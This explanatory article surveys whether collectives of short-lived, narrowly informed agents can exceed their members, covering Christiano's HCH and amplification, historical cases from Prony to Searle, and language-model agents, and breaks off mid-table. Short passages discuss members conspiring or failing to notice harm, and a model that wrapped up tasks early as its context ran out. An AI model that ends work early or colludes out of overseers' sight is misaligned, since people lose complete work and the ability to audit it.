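# Whether many short-lived, narrowly informed agents can together do what none of them can

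## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the field that tries to build AI systems that act as the people in charge of them intend. One of its questions is whether many agents, each of which works only briefly and sees only a small part of a problem, can together do something that none of them could do alone. The question took its present form in 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his doubts about a plan for safe AI by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what the plan's large groups of agents would look like in practice, and Christiano had described people who live for a single day, find one another by phone number, and have no idea of the whole. Yudkowsky could not see how such people would come to understand anything hard, unless they were blindly operating a machine that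 did the understanding for them. Christiano thought they could understand hard things, and that experiments could settle the matter.

The one-day limit is there for a practical reason. Christiano wanted to train AI systems on examples of people thinking, and nobody can collect enough examples if each one takes a person a month. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that took up the idea, gives a similar reason: the only concrete way Ought's researchers know to turn thought into training data is to record people working on many small tasks, each in a narrow context.

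Each of the one-day people is a *member*, and so is a machine in the same position. A member's *lifespan* is how long it can work, or how much text it can work through, before it ends and forgets. Its *view* is whatever it sees of the problem and of earlier work. What members learn survives only in the *hand-off notes* they leave for later members. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks that members can do separately, and combining the results. The *collective* is the members together with the rules, messages and records that connect them. The definition includes these connections because they can change the outcome even when the members stay the same. The survey article *Cognition, Distributed* cites 1993 work by Thagard on how the organisation of communication in a scientific community affects the kinds of things the community can learn.

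### What the members may lack

"A capability none of them has" can mean several things, some of them trivial, depending on what keeps an agent from doing the task alone.

A single agent may lack only time. If a city has a million ballots to count and each takes five seconds, one person needs almost 1,400 hours, while five hundred people working at once need less than three. Nobody disputes gains of this sort. When each step depends on the result of the one before, adding people doesn't speed up the work, but a chain of short-lived agents can still finish it if each can pass the state of the work to the next.

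A member may also lack information that somebody else has. If six colleagues want to meet and each knows only their own diary, none of them can name an hour when all are free until they compare. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for comparing groups of AI models fairly, gives a very pure case, which can be restated with coins. Three people each toss a coin and look only at their own, and they want to know whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the coins is no help at all; they need all three. Having many members overcomes this lack too, as long as they pass on what they know and somebody puts it together correctly. That is trivial with three coins but much harder with three thousand reports, where a member has to guess which of its facts a stranger will need.

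A collective can easily do what none of its members can if each part of the task is within some member's skill. A surgeon cannot operate and give the anaesthetic at the same time, and may not know how to give it at all, but a surgical team can do both. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) mentions the iPhone, which by the paper's figure relies on tangible contributions from about a billion people. But those people have different skills. If the members are copies of one another, they all lack the same skills, and the collective has to build a missing skill out of simpler ones. For example, someone who can only add can multiply by adding repeatedly, provided that somebody has explained the method.

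The remaining case is one where every member lacks a needed concept. Suppose a family has to choose between two loans and nobody in it knows about compound interest. Asking more relatives who don't know about it either does little good. One cousin may work the idea out, and in an ordinary family that solves the problem. But if each relative lives for only a day, the cousin has to explain it before evening in a note that tomorrow's relative can learn from with hours left to use the idea. This would probably work for compound interest. Yudkowsky imagined members who wake up knowing arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by nightfall. He asked how they would ever invent a certain optimisation method that rests on calculus, because he thought they could not learn it from such a note in time to use it.

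So the dispute concerns missing concepts, and missing skills where the members are all alike. A thought experiment from Ought rules out most of the easy cases. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. The copies are as capable and motivated as she is and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers seem immediate. They have no skills she lacks and can look up nothing she couldn't, so what they directly add is 25 hours of time. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer adds another 2,500 hours, and the tree can keep growing (Christiano's version of it is called HCH). Ought's sample question is what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. A newcomer to that physics cannot learn enough in 15 minutes, and neither can any of her copies. People disagree about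 whether 25 hours in 15-minute pieces are worth anything like 25 hours of one person's study.

### Language models as short-lived members

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued, collectives of this kind were mostly imaginary. Companies now run them as products, with language models as the members.

A *language model* (in many titles "LLM", for "large language model") is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training fixes its general knowledge, so every running copy, or *instance*, starts with the same knowledge.

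The *context window* is all the text that a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for its Claude models, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from. Windows have become large, reaching a million tokens in two models from early 2026, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. But models recall what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. This happens in all models, though the decline is gentler in some. Part of the cause is that the standard design relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens.

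Anthropic briefly defines an *agent* there as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own, though in the wider sense a person is an agent too. The model runs a search or a program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Every turn of the loop adds text to the window.

A long job therefore outlasts the instance that began it. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats another Anthropic comparison, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive each time with no memory of the last shift. Such instances are very nearly Christiano's one-day people, except that their lifespan is measured in tokens instead of hours.

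Real systems also use hand-off notes. In compaction, a model near the end of its context window summarises the contents, and a new window starts with that summary. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model keep files between sessions. A lead agent can also send out sub-agents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. All these methods lose information, and the agent choosing what to drop cannot reliably predict what a later one will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such irreversible choices as a source of failures. Its remedy is a complete log outside the window, from which a later instance can retrieve what it needs, though that instance must still identify what to look for.

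Model instances differ from the one-day people in two ways that affect how to interpret the evidence. First, an instance is narrowly informed about its task but starts with whatever calculus, law and chemistry it learned in training. An experiment with language models may therefore test the effects of limited time or a limited view on agents that already have every concept they need. Second, the limits change from one model to the next. Anthropic recalls in the same post that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context window ran out, so the engineers built in regular resets. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

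### Execution and insight, understanding and alignment

Meyerson and colleagues divide what language models do into insights (ideas, plans and strategies) and execution (following through on them). They designed their experiment to test execution. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each member of the collective received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy, then made a single move and returned it with the new position. The collective got every move right. No member had to find a strategy, because the instructions supplied one. The members already had the concept, since such models most often suggest that same strategy when given none.

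The distinction is less clean than it looks, because a decomposition is itself a plan. Ought's tutorial for programmers uses the word *recipe* for a program that describes how to break down a task, and whoever writes the recipe has already done some of the thinking. If a researcher outside the collective writes it, part of the insight comes from outside. Meyerson and colleagues propose that the collective do this work itself, by making the splitting of a task one more step on which members vote. They report promising first results with the multiplication of long numbers, though this is a modest test of insight because the procedure is already taught in school. They leave open whether there are important problems for which no suitable decomposition exists, or for which finding one would take too much computation. Anyone on Christiano's side of the argument has to hope that the work of finding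 a procedure can mostly be split up like any other work.

Capability is also separate from understanding, and both are separate from alignment. Capability is a matter of results. Here, a member understands a result if it can explain why the result is right and foresee what would change if the problem changed. A benefits office in which each clerk applies one of four hundred rules can have the capability to make correct payments even though no clerk understands why a particular widow gets the sum she gets. Two of those rules might together cut off everyone who has moved house in the past month. Even if every clerk were kind and none wanted this, it would happen because no clerk sees both rules.

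Yudkowsky's worry about alignment is that the members' good intentions cannot govern consequences they do not see. Meyerson and colleagues consider the narrow view safer, because a member with a tiny, well-defined job is easier to audit and has less chance to conspire with others. The two claims are compatible, since a clerk who sees only one rule would struggle either to organise a fraud across the whole office or to notice one.

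### The equal-effort comparison

To show that a collective adds something, one has to compare it with the same total effort spent without collaboration. If five people each spend an hour on a puzzle and do better than one person who spent an hour, they have shown only that five hours of work are better than one. For a fair comparison, one member can think for longer, or many can work separately and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, can pick the answer.

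Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into an asymmetric rule. A gain for the collective counts only if the system it is compared with used at least as much of the matched resources, which may be tokens, money, delay, separate attempts or tool calls. The experimenter must declare beforehand which resources to match. A gain is ruled out if a system that used no more of them did at least as well. His worked example takes figures from Choi and colleagues, who had five model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Over 14 pairings of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average and the debate 71.5%, but a majority vote over the five first answers was right 74.7% of the time. The proposal is a preprint by one author, but the rule needs little support beyond its logic.

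There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write $Y$ for the right answer, $C$ for everything that a single model has in front of it, and $M$ for the messages that the members of a collective make out of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has $C$ could always write the messages itself and then go on exactly as the collective would, so its best possible error rate is no worse. In their tests, on questions that require several facts in a row, they gave both sides the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single model came out best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left hardly any room to reason at all.

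The proof assumes that the single model has all of $C$ and makes perfect use of it. If the material is so long or noisy that the model loses track of it, the model is working from a damaged copy of $C$, and the inequality no longer ranks that copy against the messages. In such cases, Tran and Kiela expect collectives to match the single model and sometimes outperform it. Short-lived members with narrow views are even worse off, since none of them ever has all of $C$.

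For short-lived agents, the comparison with one long-working member is partly hypothetical. An agent that lives for one day can't work for a hundred, so the comparison measures the collective against what a member could do if it lived longer. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that his own collectives would do no better than a human who could think for as long as she liked, but he needed them to get good enough answers without her. An experimenter can run the comparison with the same members working apart, whatever their lifespan, and it isolates what their messages and notes to each other contribute.

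## Earlier cases and thought experiments, 1790s to 1990s

### The logarithm bureau

In the 1790s the French government wanted new mathematical tables to go with the metric system, which divided the right angle decimally. The engineer Gaspard de Prony took the job, then worked out that he would not live to finish it, even with three or four skilled helpers. By his own account, he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, came across the passage on the division of labour among pin-makers, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

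Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, described the result in 1832. His chapter *On the Division of Mental Labour* presents it as proof that mental work can be divided as successfully as manual work. In Babbage's telling the bureau had three sections. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas that many people could most easily work out at the same time, and did almost no arithmetic themselves. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers, handed these out, and checked what came back. Sixty to eighty others did the rest by addition and subtraction, and nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic. (Surviving pay lists suggest that no more than 20 or 25 of them worked at any one time.)

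Addition was enough because of the method of differences, which Babbage explained with the square numbers. Subtracting each square from the next gives the first differences, and subtracting each first difference from the next gives the second differences, which are always 2.

| Line | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
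| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

Suppose a worker receives only the top line: 1, 3, 2. She adds 3 to 1 and has the next square, 4. She adds 2 to 3 and has the next first difference, 5. The line after that is 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 2 = 7. She can continue for as long as she likes without multiplying anything, and without knowing that the numbers are squares. If $f(n)$ is the number on line $n$, her two rules are

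$$f(n+1) = f(n) + \Delta f(n), \qquad \Delta f(n+1) = \Delta f(n) + \Delta^2 f(n),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the first difference and $\Delta^2 f$ the second.

The differences of logarithms never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch they come close. For the logarithms of 1,000 to 1,003, both second differences are about −0.000000433. Most of Prony's logarithms ran to 14 decimal places, where even a slight drift shows, so his sheets were short and had four or five columns of differences. Prony told the French Academy of Sciences in 1824, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, that each sheet had a hundred lines. The second section supplied the top line and the third section filled in the other ninety-nine, each person doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. At most one in a hundred of the roughly 2.3 million numbers came directly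 from a formula.

With this method, a mistake carries into later results. If one first difference is too large by 1, the next square is too large by 1, the one after it by 2, and so on down the sheet. So Prony had two workshops do all the sums separately and compared the results. When a minister later asked for a pocket edition, Prony expected more errors from copying out the large tables than from calculating afresh, so he had the workers redo the calculations, which took nine days.

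According to Prony, almost no one in the bureau's third section understood the theory behind their work. He also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people of the most limited intelligence. Babbage repeats this observation, but neither man gives figures for it. The mathematicians could have explained why any number in the tables was right and what would change if the formula changed. They lacked only the time to do the sums. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, emphasizes the seven or eight people in the middle section, who broke a complicated formula into simple steps and so created the algorithms the others followed. If she is right, about a dozen people had supplied all the insight before the adding began, and the third section only had to carry out their instructions. Babbage was building a machine that he expected to replace that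 section.

Unlike Smith's pin-makers, who each had their own operation, the adders in Prony's third section all did the same thing, which makes them more like Christiano's copies.

### A stadium, a nation and a room

Prony's adders knew that they were making tables, but the participants in Dneprov's (1961) Soviet science-fiction story *The Game* don't know what their work is for. Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and gives each of them a rule for handling binary numbers. One adds his own number to whatever he hears and passes the sum to a neighbour chosen by the result. The narrator repeats only the first four digits of what he hears to the girl in front. They do this for several hours. The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence that they have translated into Russian. They had been acting out a Soviet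 computer, with the Georgian delegation as the memory that held the program, the Ukrainians holding the grammar and the Russians the dictionary. One bored student had left early, and the last word of the translation came out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort".

Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, since the translation took no thinking. A delegate called Golovin objects that single neurons don't think either, and that a thought is the joint product of many. Zarubin jokes about "machine superthoughts" filling the air above the stadium, and Golovin sits down, though Zarubin hasn't answered him. Zarubin infers that the whole doesn't think because its parts don't know what they are doing, and the same argument applied to neurons would show that people don't think. He needs a relevant difference between a brain and a stadium, but he only asserts that thinking belongs to living matter.

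Ned Block, an American philosopher, built a similar case in 1978 as an objection to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in linking inputs, outputs and other mental states. *The China Brain* starts with a crowd of little men inside a head. Each follows a single rule, which tells him what output to produce and what new state to announce for one combination of state and input. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion of them, who agree to run a human mind for an hour. Two-way radios link them to one another and to an artificial body. The nation is set up to play all the roles that a person's mental states play, but Block thought it would still lack some of those states. *Functionalism and qualia*, a set of course notes, explains that he accused functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it credits things with minds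 they do not have.

In answer to Block, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a crowd organised in this way would need at least $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$ little men to match the complexity of a mind, as Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd of that size. But the number of people needed depends heavily on how the work is divided. A device with a hundred million on-off parts has $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, more than the Churchlands' number, so giving each state to a different person is hopeless. Giving each part to a different person takes only a hundred million people.

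In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another and for handing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain background material, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers to those questions. Searle supposes the rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he concludes that running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

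The best-known reply, which philosophers call the systems reply, is the same as Golovin's. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the system understands the story even though he doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts Searle's answer, in which the man memorises the rules and the script and does all the matching in his head. Nothing is then left outside him that could do the understanding, and he still understands no Chinese.

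Searle's answer, that the man could memorise the whole system, does not settle whether the system understands Chinese. The man has no idea how the story ended when asked in English, but gives a good answer when asked in Chinese. He now has two sets of abilities in one head, with nothing passing between them. Searle relies on the English speaker's report that nothing in his head understands Chinese, but the English speaker is in no position to know. None of this proves that the memorised system does understand.

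Nobody in these arguments denies that the collective can do the task, so the arguments are poor evidence about capability. Block and Searle stipulate success. Programmers outside the room wrote Searle's rulebook, and Dneprov's professor wrote the translation program before the participants sat down. These examples do support the claim that people can carry out a complete procedure without understanding it, which Prony had already demonstrated with real people. The cases don't address whether people who understood equally little could have written the procedure.

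Whether Searle's room understands depends largely on the test. It passes if understanding means being able to explain an answer and foresee what would change it, since the room would answer those questions too. Understanding might instead require that the symbols be about something for somebody. Exchanging messages with the room can't settle that, because both sides of the dispute expect the same messages. Yudkowsky had a more practical worry when he later compared Christiano's one-day people to the man in the room, which was that the man can't check what he hands out. If a slip orders somebody's arrest, he passes it through the door without knowing what it says.

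### Procedures that nobody wrote

The bureau, the stadium and the room all run on a plan that somebody wrote beforehand. Many real collectives do without one.

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), asked how an economy makes use of facts scattered among millions of people, such as that a certain machine stands idle half the day or that a certain ship is about to sail half empty. He argued that it does so through prices. If a source of tin dries up, its price rises, and the people who use tin economise or switch to substitutes, which affects the prices of those substitutes, and so on through the economy. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to, because the change in price gives them enough information to adjust.

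Hayek argued against central planning on the ground that most of these facts never reach a central office in a form it could use. Tran and Kiela's proof favouring a single agent assumes that the agent has all the material in front of it, and Hayek denied that a planner would. Economists on the other side, such as Oskar Lange, thought that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Both sides relied on prices to carry the information but disagreed about who should set them. Hayek believed that people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it and learned to use it through long practice.

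A price is too short a message to include everything. If a tannery fouls a river and nobody can make it pay, the price of leather doesn't reflect the damage. People then buy more leather than they would if they bore the full cost, even if none of them is careless or greedy.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that a mind consists of many small agents, none of which has a mind. In his running example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on agents that begin the tower, add blocks to it and decide when to stop. The agent for adding blocks switches on others that find a block, get it and put it in place. Builder only turns other agents on and knows nothing about towers, but Builder and all the agents it turns on together seem to know how to build one.

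Minsky's agents communicate mostly by activating or suppressing one another. To explain memory, he proposed K-lines, connections that attach to the agents active when a problem is solved and can later reactivate them. The first agents come from evolution and the rest from the child's experience. Minsky credited his colleague Seymour Papert with the principle that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills a person already has. A group of identical, short-lived agents would likewise have to grow by finding new ways to manage the skills its members already have.

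The book presents a theory in short sketches, with little evidence that minds work in this particular way. Its weaker underlying claim, that parts lacking a concept can make up a whole that has it, is hard to dispute, since a person can know calculus though none of their neurons does. It is less clear whether this helps Christiano. A person takes years to learn calculus, through changes in the connections between neurons that mostly stay alive throughout. A collective of one-day people would have to make all the equivalent changes in its notes.

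*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how a US Navy crew he observed fixed their ship's position every few minutes when near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. No one sailor could have taken all the bearings and plotted them in time. The crew also relied on earlier navigators, who had developed the procedure over centuries and whose observations were recorded in the chart. The sailors knew more of the whole task than Prony's adders did. They tended to work their way up through the jobs, so a plotter had usually taken bearings himself and could notice when one looked wrong.

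In one incident, the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour, and the team suddenly had to calculate every true bearing from four numbers: the bearing relative to the ship, the heading on the magnetic compass, and two corrections for magnetism. They had no established way to share out this arithmetic, so they improvised, passing the steps back and forth, and after many attempts settled into a stable and efficient arrangement. Hutchins's reading is that the team found this arrangement before anybody in it knew that they had. Although this is a single incident, the arithmetic was familiar, and only a division of labour emerged, it comes closest of all these cases to a collective finding its own procedure while doing the task, and it took minutes rather than the centuries the navigators had taken.

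Hutchins also drew on Searle's room, which he saw as a small social system and a clear illustration that the room and the person in it have different abilities.

Worker ants really are short-lived. The biologist Deborah Gordon studied harvester ants in the Arizona desert. Their colonies last as long as the queen lives, which is 15 years or more, while a worker lives for about a year. In the 1980s she disturbed colonies in small ways, such as leaving toothpicks near the nest entrance for workers to clear, and counted how many ants switched to each task. Colonies at least five years old responded much more consistently from one trial to the next than two-year-old colonies. The workers in the older colonies were no older than those in the younger ones, so the consistency cannot have come from individual workers' experience.

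Gordon suspected that older colonies behave differently from younger ones because they have many more workers, and so more contacts between them. When two ants touch antennae, each can smell what kind of work the other has been doing, and the frequency of these meetings affects what an ant does next. Natural selection shaped these rules over a vast number of generations, as colonies that responded badly left fewer descendants. That process is too slow to help a colony facing a new problem.

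Some ants also pass on particular knowledge. European wood ants use the same trails year after year, and the biologist Rainer Rosengren found that the trails survive the winter because in spring an old worker walks her usual trail with a young one beside her. The old ant soon dies, and the young one keeps using the trail.

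## Christiano's tree of short-lived humans, 2016 to 2018

The members of the collective that Christiano described in January 2016 never meet, unlike old and young wood ants, which can walk a trail together. They can pass on only what they write in a question or an answer. Christiano defined the collective in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that he republished on the forum LessWrong in 2018. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Using it is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Yudkowsky came up with the self-referential name HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

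Christiano meant HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", not as a machine that anyone could build. It had plenty of problems, but he knew of nothing better.

The definition is circular, and a reader on LessWrong asked how the chain of copies ever ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, no copy does any work. The definition then doesn't even settle what the answer is. "Seven" would satisfy it and so would "eight", because either way the machine's answer is the one Hugh would give. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined in such cases. The problem goes away if each copy answers what it can and otherwise asks only easier questions than the one it received. A designer can also limit the depth. Write $H(Q)$ for a person's unaided answer to a question $Q$, and $H(Q;A)$ for her answer when she can consult a system $A$.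 Then

$$A_0(Q)=H(Q), \qquad A_n(Q)=H(Q;A_{n-1}).$$

$A_0$ is one person alone, and $A_6$ is a person with six levels of copies below her.

### One question, down the tree and back up

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. In the small version below, with invented figures, a city is choosing between a tram line and a fast bus line. Five members work on the question. Three of them ask nobody else and take their figures from the design documents.

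| Member | Question she sees | Subquestions she sends | Answers she sees | Answer she returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Should the city build the tram or the bus line? | What would each cost over 30 years? How many passengers would each carry a day? | Tram 380 million, bus 340 million. Tram 30,000, bus 20,000. | The tram |
| Cost | What would each cost over 30 years? | What would each cost to build? What would each cost to run for a year? | Tram 200 million, bus 40 million. Tram 6 million, bus 10 million. | Tram 380 million, bus 340 million |
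| Building | What would each cost to build? | None | None | Tram 200 million, bus 40 million |
| Running | What would each cost to run for a year? | None | None | Tram 6 million, bus 10 million |
| Passengers | How many passengers would each carry a day? | None | None | Tram 30,000, bus 20,000 |

The root never sees what either line costs to build. The member who works out the running costs doesn't know that anyone will use them to choose a line. The root decides that 10,000 more passengers a day are worth another 40 million, which is a value judgment. Christiano and colleagues expected that combining answers would involve many such judgments, and they hoped that an AI system would learn them along with the facts.

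Suppose the running costs are based on diesel buses, but the city has already decided on electric ones. The root can take this into account only if the member below the cost member mentions the fuel and the cost member passes it on.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the 2016 version, a copy answers once and vanishes. If the root wonders about the fuel, she has to ask a new copy, who starts from nothing and may make different assumptions. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that this version is now called weak HCH, because a later post, *Strong HCH*, extended the definition.

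In strong HCH a member can consult the same copy again, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how. When a member creates a copy, she gets a *pointer* to it, a label such as @1 that she can use to reach the copy later or include in a message to somebody else. The cost member could return "380 and 340 million; for the running costs, ask @1", and the root could then ask @1 about the fuel. Every exchange produces a new pointer, while the old one still leads to the copy as it was before the exchange. So if the root wants to rephrase a question, she can use the old pointer to ask a copy that hasn't seen the first version.

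Nobody can save and reload a real person. Ought instead shows a new worker the written record of the earlier one's work, and accepts the loss of anything the earlier worker had in mind but didn't write down.

Strong HCH also makes it harder to define a short life. A copy that remembers a thousand follow-up questions has had a long life, and the root might do best to keep talking to that copy and ignore the rest of the tree. To prevent this, a designer would have to limit a copy's total time or the length of the record it works from.

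### Questions too long to read

A member can't read a novel in fifteen minutes, so she can't answer a question about one if the message has to contain the whole book. Pointers partly solve this problem because they can refer to text as well as to copies. A member might receive the question "Does anyone in #1 betray the narrator?", where #1 stands for the novel. When she opens #1, she sees only "the first half, #2, and the second half, #3", and she asks a different copy the same question about each half. If the novel has 512 pages, nine rounds of halving reduce it to single pages. The job takes 1,023 members, each of whom reads either one page or two short answers. They could still miss a betrayal that is apparent only from comparing a promise on page 40 with a letter on page 400. To catch it, a member would have to think of asking for promises and letters.

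Christiano's *meta-execution* extends this to the members' own decisions. In an ordinary tree, a member reads her question and chooses what to do next, such as sending a subquestion. In meta-execution, another tree of members makes that choice for her. They receive the task "What should a member do who is in situation #1?", and everything about the situation, including the wording of her question, is behind pointers. In Ought's illustration, #1 opens into a first word and the remaining words, and the first word opens into a first letter and the remaining letters. The question can be any length because no member has to read all of it.

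The members can sometimes decide what to do without opening a pointer. To find the smallest number in a list, they can split the list in two, find the smallest number in each half and compare the results. This works for any list, so the collective can reuse the decision. Ought also mentions a possible safety benefit, because a text that would make a person malfunction if she read it whole might do no harm in pieces. But meta-execution multiplies the number of members needed. If one decision takes a thousand members, a job with a thousand decisions takes a million.

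A tree with pointers can, in principle, run any program that a computer can run. Ought's argument uses the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can imitate every other computer. Each member of the tree carries out one step and needs to see only the current place on the tape. If a tree with enough members and no mistakes still fails at a problem that some program could solve, it is because the members couldn't find that program by working in 15-minute pieces.

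### How much thinking a tree contains

If every member sends ten subquestions and there are six levels below the root, the number of members is

$$1+10+10^2+10^3+10^4+10^5+10^6=1{,}111{,}111.$$

At 15 minutes each, they work for about 278,000 hours, or 139 working years of 2,000 hours. The root still works for 15 minutes.

The million members at the bottom have nine-tenths of that time and nobody to ask, so the levels above must split the original question into pieces that one person can answer alone in 15 minutes. The other 111,111 members have about 28,000 hours between them for splitting questions and combining answers.

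A budget of this size is well suited to broad tasks, such as checking a million documents for a particular clause. It can also support long chains of reasoning, because answers seem immediate and a member can read one before she writes her next question. If every member works that way and passes the results along, each piece of work can build on all the pieces before it.

The budget doesn't give the root more time to read. At 250 words a minute, she could read 3,750 words if she did nothing else, or 375 for each of her ten answers. She can learn what more than a million people have found out only if it fits into those words. If the right answer depends on an idea that she couldn't grasp from 375 words, adding a seventh level of ten million more members might make the answer more reliable, but it wouldn't help her understand it.

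A larger tree also duplicates more work and makes more mistakes. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that different branches in weak HCH might prove the same lemma thousands of times because they can't see one another's work. If each member gets one question in 10,000 wrong, about 111 members will return a wrong answer, and one wrong answer near the top can spoil the result.

Another commenter asked Christiano what a tree could do if it had ten levels in total and each member had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would have 1.1 billion members and do about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could do something in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the members could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become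 fluent in calculus, and asked what the members at each level would do with their day. Christiano didn't reply in that thread, so his estimate remains an intuition without a worked example.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can hire a million people to answer one question, so Christiano planned to train a model to give the answers that a tree of that many people would give, while running only one level of the tree at a time.

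Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the human expert and $X$ for the model. In the *amplification* step, $H$ receives a question, sends a few subquestions to copies of $X$, and combines their answers. They call the combined system of $H$ and the copies $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. In the *distillation* step, they train $X$ to give the amplified system's answers without using subquestions. The two steps then repeat with the improved $X$.

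At first $X$ answers at random and is no help, so $X$ learns only the easy answers that $H$ can give alone. With those available, $H$ can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ learns these too. In symbols,

$$X_0 \approx H, \qquad X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n).$$

If the copying introduced no errors, $X_6$ would answer like $A_6$, the tree of 1,111,111 people. Yet each training example would have required only 15 minutes of one person's time and ten answers from the model.

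AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network suggested, trained the network to suggest those, and searched again with the improved network. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while amplification has no such rule for deciding which transit system is best. Its only standard for a good answer is the way $H$ splits questions and combines answers.

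Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, $X$ still has something to learn. But $X$ imitates the amplified system, and in the 2018 experiments it was always less accurate than that system. If that loss cancels the gain from working together, the loop stops making progress. In 2016 Christiano noted that a version of HCH built from a prediction program can't be more capable than the program itself, and he guessed that it would be less capable.

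The tree is not used after training. Christiano and colleagues expect that $X$ may solve a problem in a completely different way from the decomposition it learned from, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since splitting a problem up can be very inefficient. The disadvantage is that a person no longer has subquestions and answers to check.

Yudkowsky (2018) reports in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the one-day limit exists because the loop needs training examples. Suppose training takes 24,000 examples of $H$ at work, the most that any toy problem in the 2018 experiments needed. If each example takes 15 minutes, producing them all takes three working years, or three months for a team of twelve. If each takes a day, the total is 96 working years, and if each takes a month, it is 2,000.

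### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small problems about lists, tables and networks. They used a program they had written, rather than human experts, as $H$. The program already contained a suitable way to split up each problem.

One of the problems is like following slips of paper through 64 numbered lockers. Each locker holds a slip with a locker number on it, and every number appears exactly once. The task is to find which locker one reaches from a given start after, for example, 13 slips. The program uses $X$ to find where the first 6 slips lead, uses it again for the next 6, and then reads the last slip itself. It halves longer chains in the same way. Without a trained $X$ this saves no work, because 32 slips become two lots of 16, then four of 8, and eventually 32 single slips. It saves work once $X$ has learned to answer the 16-slip question in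 one step.

| Problem | What $X$ had to answer | Examples of $H$ at work |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a chain of up to 63 slips lead? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that is defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the table entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does the group containing this point have? | 20,000 |
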